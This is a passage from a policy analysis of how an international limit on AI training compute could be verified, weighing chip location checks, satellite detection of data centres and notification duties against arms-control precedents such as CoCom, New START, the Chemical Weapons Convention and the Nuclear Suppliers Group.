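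One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would limit what location checks could reveal about China. It would ban sales there of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If both bills pass, the newest American chips in China will be there illegally, and location checks will mainly help to find chips that smugglers have diverted. At a Senate hearing on the day of Scott's decision, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Catching smugglers would help enforce a policy of denying China advanced chips, but it would not show whether China was keeping to a limit on training.

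Like built-in meters, location checks work only on chips that the exporter makes, and may not work on older models. Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting these or phasing them out, but either would require the owner's help. If a chip stops replying, the exporter learns that something has changed, but not what or where.

Remote disabling has the same gap, because switching off a chip does not reveal what it was computing. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a "kill switch", which could punish a violation that inspectors had already found. In August 2025 Nvidia said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

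Chip-based reporting could come closer to detecting violations of a training limit. Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent: Nvidia once sold graphics cards whose firmware could detect when an owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Similar firmware might detect prohibited training, though it would have the same limits as a built-in meter.

### A limit on training

If two states agree not to train any model with more than a fixed number of operations, an outside observer has to worry about both secret data centres and secret work in known ones.

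The time a secret data centre needs to break the limit is the number of operations the limit allows divided by the cluster's speed. The table uses the same assumption of 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100-equivalent. The three limits come from proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Size of hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
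|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 792 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be fairly hard to break in secret, because a state would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents to reach it within a year, and a site of that size would be difficult to hide. A cluster of only 1,000 could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and satellites would probably not find it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect safe limits to fall as algorithms improve, which would make satellite monitoring less adequate even if the satellites improved somewhat.

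Known data centres are harder to check, even if the limit on training is high. A state could exceed a limit of 10^27 operations in less than ten months at a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images would show an ordinary working data centre throughout. An observer therefore cannot verify a training limit unilaterally while states keep large data centres for other uses.

Negotiators could avoid this by limiting data centres instead of training. *A Narrow Path*, one of the proposals in the comparison, would cap processing speed at 10^19 operations a second. At 16-bit precision that is about 10,000 H100s, close to the size at which satellite detection seems to become reliable. A visible site above the cap would be evidence of a violation. In the participation condition, this rule lowers C, the harm from disclosure, because nobody has to enter the building. It also greatly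 increases F, the progress a state gives up, because it would prohibit the large data centres that companies use for ordinary commercial services.

### A duty to notify

A duty to announce new data centres is much easier to check from outside. Suppose each state must report every site above 10 megawatts before it begins operating. Observers can compare these reports with satellite images, and a large unreported site that is operating is a violation whatever its chips are doing. No state has to reveal its models or admit inspectors.

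Epoch AI, a research group, has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that house about 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Governments have better satellites and their own intelligence. Exporting states also have customs records, which might reveal that a region imports far more chips than its declared sites could use. A state could still hide a site, perhaps one with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, but it would have less reason to risk detection if it could build the same site legally by reporting it.

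If states had a duty to announce training runs, outside observers could not tell when a state had left one off its list, for the same reason that they cannot verify a training limit. Unilateral observation could support an agreement to declare large data centres, and perhaps one to cap their size. An agreement about training would need inspectors or trusted hardware inside the declared sites. Satellites and trade records would help to show whether the list of sites was complete.

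## How do regimes that deny technology differ from regimes that inspect it?

A denial regime is an arrangement among suppliers to withhold a technology, and it works without the target's agreement. Cooperative verification means checking that a state keeps a commitment, using access the state has agreed to give. Withholding chips from a state does not put inspectors or trusted hardware inside its data centres. Governments have decades of experience with both approaches, mostly from trying to control weapons.

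### Supplier clubs and inspection treaties

The closest precedent for today's chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1950, the United States and its allies used it to limit sales of arms, nuclear equipment and advanced industrial goods to the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom had no founding treaty. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a target country needed the consent of all the other members, while the Soviet Union had no say in the decision.

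The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) applies the same idea to missiles. The G7 countries set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Members agree to refuse almost all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, so a member can interpret the rules more loosely without the others' agreement, as the United States did in 2020 to sell more large drones.

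Inspection treaties need the agreement of the states they restrict. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each could inspect the other's sites at short notice 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five, and 10 times a year for the five after that. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year.

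The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has 193 members. Its inspectors visit declared plants routinely, and a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection". *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that such an inspection can start at 12 hours' notice and that the accused state cannot refuse it.

| Regime | Who has to agree | What members check | How cheating comes to light | Status in December 2026 |
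|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | The suppliers, unanimously | Their own exports | Intelligence, customs work and informants | Dissolved in 1994 |
| MTCR | The suppliers, by consensus | Their own exports | Intelligence and shared warnings about buyers | Active, without China |
| INF Treaty | Both parties | Missile bases and one factory in each country | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Ended in 2019 |
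| New START | Both parties | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |
| CWC | Every member | Declared stockpiles and chemical plants | Routine and challenge inspections | In force |

CoCom's members knew what they had sold to the Soviet Union, but CoCom could not show them how many missiles the Soviets had built with their own machines. Members could also miss sales by their own companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom had no inspectors who might have noticed the equipment in a Soviet shipyard. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale in 1985, when the machines were already in use.

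A right to inspect does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for a challenge inspection, although members accused one another of cheating.

The two kinds of regime also burden different parties. Under a denial regime, suppliers lose sales and the target has to buy elsewhere, make its own or do without. Inspections cost little compared with weapons, but the inspected state has to give up secrets.

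A denial regime lasts only as long as the suppliers agree on whom to deny. CoCom dissolved after the Soviet collapse, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia. Its members decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the control lists. An inspection treaty can end when a single party leaves. Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

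The end of New START was more gradual. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2023 Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that the United States responded by withholding its data. American officials still reported that Russia was below the limits when the treaty expired, according to *After New START* (2026). They could not be as sure about the number of warheads, because inspectors were no longer counting them.

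Russia had offered to keep the limits voluntarily for another year, but an American official called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. Washington wants China to join a new treaty, but China is resisting, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). Blinova (2026) reported for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, that the three countries' leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that they needed to reduce nuclear risks. No treaty now gives Washington or Moscow the right to inspect the other's strategic forces.

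### Why states refuse access

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse to let inspectors in because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help defeat the state they are inspecting. They think a common explanation for why arms control is rare, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

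Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the arming state will keep a deal only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is the amount the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The monitoring state can use this saving to reward compliance. λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much more the arming state gains from having the new weapons than from being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward that a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

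Suppose S = 10, G = 40, λ = 0.2 and k = 1. The temptation is (0.2 × 40) − 1 = 7, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 0.625. If satellites alone give a detection chance of 0.4, the monitor needs inspectors.

But inspections also improve the monitor's chances in a war. Beyond some level of access, the monitor would do better to break the deal and exploit what it had learned. A deal needs a detection chance of at least 0.625, so if the highest safe chance is 0.5, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one. If negotiators can redesign the inspections to raise that maximum to 0.7, a deal can work anywhere between 0.625 and 0.7. The harm from disclosure, C, was fixed in the participation condition used earlier, but in this model it grows with access, and better inspection design can reduce it.

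Coe and Vaynman find examples of all three outcomes:

- **Satellites or spies are enough.** The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspections, because nobody could hide a battleship under construction for years.
- **Inspections are necessary but too dangerous.** To confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes in the 1990s, inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed those visits, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons.
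- **Negotiators make inspections safer.** The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty gave inspectors permanent access to only one factory in each country. A sensor at the Soviet factory could show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

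The evidence comes from government records, which is a strength, but motives are hard to separate even in those records. British officials between the wars feared that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" in their defences. But a government could also have had ordinary political reasons to hide weak defences from its own voters. Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic opponents can block a treaty, but argue that these opponents succeed mainly because states cannot safely offer the access that would satisfy them.

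### Three inspections or seven?

The nuclear test ban talks show both the fear of exposure and the domestic politics. In 1958, scientists from both blocs concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But some earthquakes looked like explosions on a seismograph, and someone would have to visit the site to tell them apart.

At first the United States wanted about 20 visits a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces this number to the idea of sampling 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three visits in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies".

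In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three inspections, partly because of a misunderstanding. The Soviet side believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The two conversations in question took place without an interpreter, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

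The United States reduced its demand to seven inspections in February 1963, and President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev did not raise his offer, and in July he withdrew it. The treaty signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but underground testing continued.

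The two governments' proposals for a comprehensive ban differed by four visits, but they had also failed to agree on how inspections would work. Neither number of visits would have made the ban easy to verify. If twenty visits a year covered 20 percent of unidentified events, there were about 100 such events a year. Suppose that five of these were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random.

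| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting at least one of the five test sites |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 7 | 31% |
| 20 | 68% |

Inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious events, but would still have missed some tests. Whether a 31 percent chance of exposure deters cheating depends on what a government would lose if caught. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

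Domestic politics affected the American judgement. Senior officials were prepared to accept an imperfect system, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing. There is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's account on the Soviet side. Khrushchev regarded more than three visits as spying, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason for suspicion, because President Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

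### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

Some technologies make this conflict much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assess each technology that states have used to arm themselves by how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how far the armed forces and the civilian economy have integrated it into their other work. A technology whose uses are hard to distinguish requires closer inspection. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is riskier, because an inspector who has come to check one thing can learn about many others.

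| | Few uses | Integrated into many activities |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships and combat aircraft: states rely on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, satellites: almost no limits |

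Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group, which includes anti-satellite weapons, the "dead zone". Talks on banning these weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. Inspections might have settled such arguments, but American officials feared what they would reveal about the satellites that US forces and companies depended on.

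Nuclear inspections were easier to accept than data-centre inspections would be, because nuclear facilities have few uses and usually stand apart from other military sites. West German officials who objected to inspections in 1967 worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear industry and did not mention wider military risks. This weakens the common comparison between an AI inspectorate and the IAEA. An inspector learns little about a country's army from a uranium enrichment plant, but the machines in a data centre may also serve that country's banks and intelligence agencies.

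The pattern across 24 technologies is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and only two fall in the easiest group. One of those is the long-range missile, for which the evidence can be read in different ways. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites for the success of missile talks in the early 1970s, after similar talks had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the missiles. The Soviet Union had started to base them in underground silos, which looked nothing like the launch pads of its space programme.

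### AI data centres

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to limit military AI to fail because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and because states will use AI in so many activities that inspecting it will be dangerous. They recommend rules about what states do with AI instead of rules about what they possess, although a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

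This forecast does not carry over directly to computing power. Vaynman and Volpe's data cover only complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. A limit on computing power also need not distinguish between military and civilian uses, and the cap on data centres discussed earlier would apply to both. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles between the wars, including civilian ones, and checked the ban without inspections, but at enormous cost to their economies.

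A rule about training runs is much closer to the dead zone. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. The agreement would give warning of training without limiting it. To confirm that a run was the declared size, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The monitor could also use this information to work out how fast the other state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

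Daley's main worry is that better monitoring could make states less willing to accept it:

1. AI systems become better at drawing conclusions from monitoring data, including conclusions that have nothing to do with compliance. A series of reports about total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.
2. The inspected state expects this and restricts what it will share.
3. With less data, the monitoring state is less sure that the other is complying.
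4. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
5. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis has two opposing effects. It lets a monitor reach a given chance of detection with less data, which makes a deal easier. It also lets the monitor learn more from each piece of data, which makes a deal harder. Daley's loop needs the second effect to be larger. Daley gives reasons why it might be, but measures neither effect.

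The test-ban talks contain evidence for both sides. In 1959 new American data suggested, wrongly, that scientists had underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes, and the disagreement over verification grew, which fits Daley's account. But by 1963 better seismology had made the American insistence on inspections seem unwarranted, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, and the United States had cut the number it demanded from 20 to seven. Seismographs outside the Soviet Union could improve without the Soviets handing over more information. So can satellites, which makes Daley's argument more worrying for chip logs than for satellite photographs of cooling towers.

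Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can check what the other side has collected and kept. That would be a more general version of the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Daley says it is still a matter of conjecture whether such monitoring can work for AI chips when a government is trying to defeat it.

### Did denial ever prepare the way for inspection?

CoCom is weak evidence either way. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors under the INF Treaty while CoCom was still restricting its imports, so denial did not make inspection impossible. But Coe and Vaynman attribute the Soviet change of mind to safer inspection procedures and to Soviet leaders concluding that their generals had exaggerated the risks. They do not mention any offer of Western technology.

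Elsewhere, denial has added to distrust. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention an inspection system, and Daley lists export controls among the disputes that contributed to the protocol's failure. In 1992 China agreed to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime as the United States lifted sanctions on Chinese companies. The following year Washington imposed new sanctions over missile equipment sent to Pakistan. The two governments had not agreed on inspections or any other way to check China's promise, so they argued about intelligence that only one of them had seen.

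Iraq shows the limits of pressure. It had lost a war and was under a near-total trade embargo, which gave other countries far more leverage over it than anyone has over China. That leverage got inspectors into Iraq but did not secure its full cooperation, because Saddam Hussein believed that complying could get him killed.

A better precedent for denial leading to inspection is CoCom, which in 1990 began to relax its controls on Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia in return for safeguards against diversion, including checks on how buyers used the goods. This conditional supply worked, but those countries had just left the Soviet camp and wanted to join the West, so the offer let them prove a change of policy they had already made.

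The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a harder test, since Iran and the United States remained adversaries. Wasil and colleagues describe how UN sanctions led to negotiations in which Iran accepted extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. But Coe and Vaynman point out that the monitoring covered reactors and centrifuge plants, not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Sanctions therefore won access to sites that Iran could disclose fairly safely. The United States withdrew in 2018 while Iran was still complying, and Iran then gradually stopped complying too. Any state considering a similar bargain over chips has reason to doubt that the supplier will keep its promise.

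The Chemical Weapons Convention combines denial with inspection. Since 2000, its members have been barred from trading certain weapons precursors with countries outside the convention. The prospect of losing exports gave chemical companies a reason to support joining, and the American industry lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997. The countries that imposed this restriction had opened their own chemical plants to the same inspections that new members would have to accept. The United States has not offered to open its data centres to inspection, so China has no comparable arrangement to join.

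## Did nuclear suppliers turn control over exports into inspections?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the best historical evidence against the claim that control over exports cannot produce inspections. Its members include all the main exporters of reactors and nuclear fuel. Since 1992 they have agreed not to make significant new sales to a state without nuclear weapons unless it lets international inspectors check all its nuclear material, including material it produced itself. They therefore require the kind of access that suppliers supposedly cannot get. It is harder to tell whether this condition won that access, because the states that agreed to inspections had other reasons to do so.

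### One reactor or the whole country

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under item-specific safeguards, inspectors check only what a state imported and whatever it makes with the import. If a state imports one reactor and builds another, inspectors may inspect only the first. Full-scope safeguards cover the nuclear material in both.

The difference matters even if nobody misuses the imported reactor. Suppose a state mines 100 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactor needs 80, which leaves 20 for a military reactor. If a foreign supplier sells it 80 tonnes for the power reactor under item-specific safeguards, the state can use all 100 tonnes of its own uranium for military purposes. Inspectors would correctly report that the imported uranium had stayed in the power reactor. Inspecting only imported AI chips would leave a similar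 gap, because a state could run its commercial work on those chips and use its own chips for secret training.

### Why the suppliers disagreed in the 1970s

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with the help of Canadian and American technology. CIRUS, the research reactor Canada had supplied, had no IAEA safeguards, partly because the two governments had agreed on the sale before the agency existed. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses British government files to trace how nuclear suppliers responded.

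The United States invited six other exporters to confidential talks: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. They soon agreed on a list of items that suppliers should export only under safeguards, and agreed that buyers must guard the items and promise not to use them for explosives. They could not agree whether a buyer also had to open the rest of its nuclear programme to inspection.

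By September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour of full-scope safeguards and thought two more would accept them if France did. But France had ruled them out before the talks began. It had not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it considered discriminatory, and it did not want a nuclear version of CoCom. Britain explored a compromise in which safeguards would spread by "contamination" to any plant that handled safeguarded material, but officials expected the French to dislike this almost as much. The guidelines the group published in 1978, when it had fifteen members, did not settle the question.

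The full group then did not meet for more than thirteen years. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993), Tadeusz Strulak, the Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, blames commercial interest and argues that some suppliers did not want to go beyond the conditions they had already accepted. Stewart gives more weight to France's attitude to the NPT and to President Carter's decision to concentrate on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. These explanations are compatible, since a government that insists on judging each export separately can also sell to buyers its competitors turn away. Stewart's evidence on France is partly second-hand, because the files record what British officials understood French motives to be.

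The gap in meetings made it harder to respond to Pakistan. As early as 1976, Britain had signs that Pakistan wanted inverters. These control the power supply to electric motors and, at high frequencies, can run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The suppliers' list did not cover inverters because ordinary factories use them too. Without a forum for agreeing a joint rule, British officials had to approach other manufacturing countries one at a time. Stewart dates Pakistan's first working centrifuges to 1978.

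Some suppliers acted alone in making full-scope safeguards a condition of their exports. According to Strulak, Canada did so in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978. Japan waited until 1989 and Germany until 1990. Throughout this period, a buyer that objected could look for a supplier with easier terms. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that such competition is a key factor in the spread of nuclear weapons, and that fewer states can get what they need when suppliers act as a cartel.

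### The Warsaw statement

In 1991, a secret Iraqi weapons programme that had used imported equipment came to light after the Gulf War, and France decided to join the NPT. The suppliers then reached agreement. With France in the treaty, every supplier in the group would belong to it, so the new condition would no longer disrupt trade among them.

On 3 April 1992, 27 states meeting in Warsaw adopted the policy set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), which the agency circulated as INFCIRC/405. The policy applies to the nuclear facilities, equipment, components, material and technology on the suppliers' list. A supplier may approve a sale to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has an IAEA safeguards agreement in force covering all "source and special fissionable material" (mainly uranium, thorium and plutonium) in its current and future peaceful activities.

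A supplier may make an exception for items essential to the safe operation of an existing facility if safeguards apply there. The policy also exempts existing agreements and contracts. In its press statement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) said the condition applied to "significant, new nuclear exports", which leaves some room for argument about what is significant.

The condition is a political commitment by exporters, and each government carries it out through its own laws. The group has no formal way to enforce it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members wrote the condition into their guidelines in Lucerne in 1993 and made 3 April 1992 the cut-off date for exempt contracts.

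The Warsaw statement changed little for most importers, because non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined the NPT had already promised to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The condition mainly affected states outside the treaty, including some that had built weapons. The NPT recognises only the five countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India, Israel and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states whatever weapons they have.

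Full-scope safeguards can also miss a secret programme, as they did in Iraq while it was an NPT member. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, explain that a standard full-scope agreement lets the IAEA conclude only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. To rule out undeclared material, the IAEA needs an "additional protocol", a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

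### Did the condition produce consent?

The table covers six states that were outside the NPT in 1990 and so had something to concede, which makes them a useful test of the condition.

| State | Full-scope safeguards | Joined the NPT | Other reasons for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Signed December 1991 | 1995 | Better relations with Brazil, return to civilian rule |
| Brazil | Signed December 1991 | 1998 | Better relations with Argentina, return to civilian rule |
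| South Africa | Signed September 1991 | 1991 | End of the Cold War, negotiations to end apartheid |
| India | Never accepted | No | Rivalry with China and Pakistan, own nuclear industry |
| Pakistan | Never accepted | No | Rivalry with India, covert purchases |
| Israel | Never accepted | No | Regional threats, American tolerance |

Three of the six states had signed before the Warsaw statement, and the other three still have not, so the joint condition did not persuade any of them to sign. It may have sped up ratification, because buyers needed an agreement in force and the one covering Argentina and Brazil took effect only in March 1994. The conditions that individual suppliers had set earlier, especially Canada, the United States and Germany, are more likely to have led states to sign.

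#### Argentina and Brazil

In the mid-1970s Brazil wanted the full nuclear fuel cycle, including the plants that can make bomb material. Gheorghe lists France, Israel, Japan, the United States and West Germany among the countries Brazil approached for help. The publisher's description of Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, names Brazil as a latecomer that met a "coordinated wall of supplier discipline". The suppliers made the technology harder to get, but Brazil and Argentina both learned to enrich uranium anyway. Argentina told Brazil of its success in 1983, and Brazil told Argentina of its own in 1987.

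By then they had been cooperating for several years. They had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980, when the armed forces governed both countries, so democracy cannot fully explain their cooperation. They worked together much more closely after civilian government returned to Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The two presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in November 1985, and a joint working group met seven times over the next three years. In July 1991 the two governments set up ABACC, an agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. That December they signed the agreement that brought in the IAEA to inspect alongside ABACC.

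Pressure from suppliers probably mattered more to Argentina than to Brazil. Argentina's foreign ministry believed that staying outside the NPT was limiting the country's access to nuclear technology, and Argentina adopted the suppliers' guidelines in December 1992. Brazilian officials saw less to gain from the treaty, and some still regard joining it as a mistake.

In the participation condition used earlier, suppliers could offer Argentina and Brazil S, the value of the goods. Each country also got B, the verified restraint of its rival, which no exporter could have provided. The best evidence that leverage works therefore comes from two states that were also inspecting each other.

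#### South Africa

The suppliers' controls did not stop South Africa from building a small nuclear arsenal. It later dismantled the weapons, joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed a full-scope safeguards agreement that September. By then it had withdrawn its forces from Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white minority government was negotiating a transfer of power, all of which made the arsenal less useful and riskier to keep.

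Access to nuclear trade may still have made the decision more attractive. By 1993 Strulak thought South Africa had a better chance of joining the suppliers' group than Brazil did. But the timing fits the political changes so well that any effect of supply pressure is hard to detect. The United States had not always made inspection its priority. Bell (2023) describes American deals that kept the arsenals of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan "opaque", or not openly declared.

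#### India, Pakistan and Israel

India got much of what it needed while suppliers were still competing. In July 1955, as the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor near Bombay, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then neither confirmed nor denied a Soviet deal. Gheorghe finds that such bargaining won India better technology, financing and terms from Washington than Moscow would have given. India also refused to put its imported facilities under international safeguards, preferring separate arrangements with each supplier.

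After 1992, India could still import some nuclear supplies under exceptions to the Warsaw statement. According to NTI, Russia continued to honour an older contract and sold India nuclear fuel on safety grounds. On 6 September 2008, the suppliers exempted India from the full-scope requirement. India agreed to IAEA safeguards on its civilian facilities but not on its military ones.

The exemption supports both sides of the argument about leverage. After 34 years of restrictions, the promise of nuclear trade helped get inspectors into more Indian facilities. But India kept its weapons and the secrecy around them, and the suppliers gave up their main condition. Critics of the NPT in Brazil's government noticed that India had stayed outside the treaty and got a special deal, while Brazil had joined and still faced restrictions. China has since refused to let India join the suppliers' group unless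 it signs the NPT.

Pakistan got around the suppliers in a different way, by concentrating on enrichment after France agreed under American pressure to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant. A. Q. Khan provided centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment company, and used contacts among its suppliers to buy parts. Cancelling the plant blocked the reprocessing route to a bomb but gave no one the right to inspect Pakistan's enrichment work.

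Israel had also used the competitive market of the early Cold War to advance its nuclear programme. By 1992 the suppliers could refuse it new reactors, but they could not take back what it had learned and built. If a state already has what it wanted from a technology, a supplier has much less to offer it in exchange for inspections.

### What research finds about supply pressure

Gheorghe counts ten states that acquired nuclear weapons by 2014. Seven did so between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed fairly freely, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, when the suppliers' rules were tightest. The rate fell from about one every four years in the first period to one in 24 years in the last.

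The trend fits the cartel theory, but ten cases is a small sample, and other things changed over the same period. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the United States made more credible threats of sanctions later in the decade. Gheorghe also counts which states got the bomb, not which accepted inspectors, so the count is better evidence that suppliers can deny technology than that they can get states to accept inspections.

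American sanctions seem to have had a similar effect. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) finds, using data from 1950 to 2000, that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. States that depended heavily on the United States had the most to lose and mostly never started. The United States therefore imposed sanctions on the states least likely to give in, which made sanctions look less effective than they were.

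The six cases above have the same problem. A state that quietly accepted full-scope safeguards to buy a reactor would not appear among the famous holdouts, so the table may understate what suppliers achieved. But one reviewer, in a discussion of Miller's work on the scholarly forum ISSF, points out that suppliers were tightening their rules in the mid-1970s, alongside the sanctions. A state that gave up its plans at that time could have been responding to either the rules or the sanctions.

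*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state could now make a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. If so, states can refuse a supplier's conditions and still enrich uranium, though perhaps more slowly. This objection to supply controls is weaker for advanced AI chips, because a basic centrifuge is enough to make material for a bomb, whereas decades-old chips are a poor substitute for an H200.

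Supplying civilian technology can also create the proliferation risk that inspections are meant to prevent. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Some states may have sought this help because they were already interested in weapons, which would make the help look more dangerous than it was. Still, supplying technology on condition of inspections carries a risk that refusing to supply it does not, because the buyer keeps the technology if the inspections end.

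*The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021), however, compares policies for persuading states to give up nuclear programmes and finds that offers of lasting cooperation are most likely to succeed, while some prominent coercive policies are most likely to backfire. This suggests that promising continued supply may work better than threatening to cut it off.

### When the leverage worked

South Korea is a clearer example of supplier leverage than any of the six states in the table. In the early 1970s it wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France, which together could have given it the means to make a bomb. In April 1975, while it was pursuing the Canadian reactors, it ratified the NPT, which committed it to full-scope safeguards.

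The United States then tried to stop the French sale. It first offered South Korea a place in a multinational reprocessing centre, but Seoul saw a chance to play suppliers off against each other. American officials turned to the suppliers instead. Gheorghe writes that France agreed to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Washington warned that it would stop financing reactors it had already sold and end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

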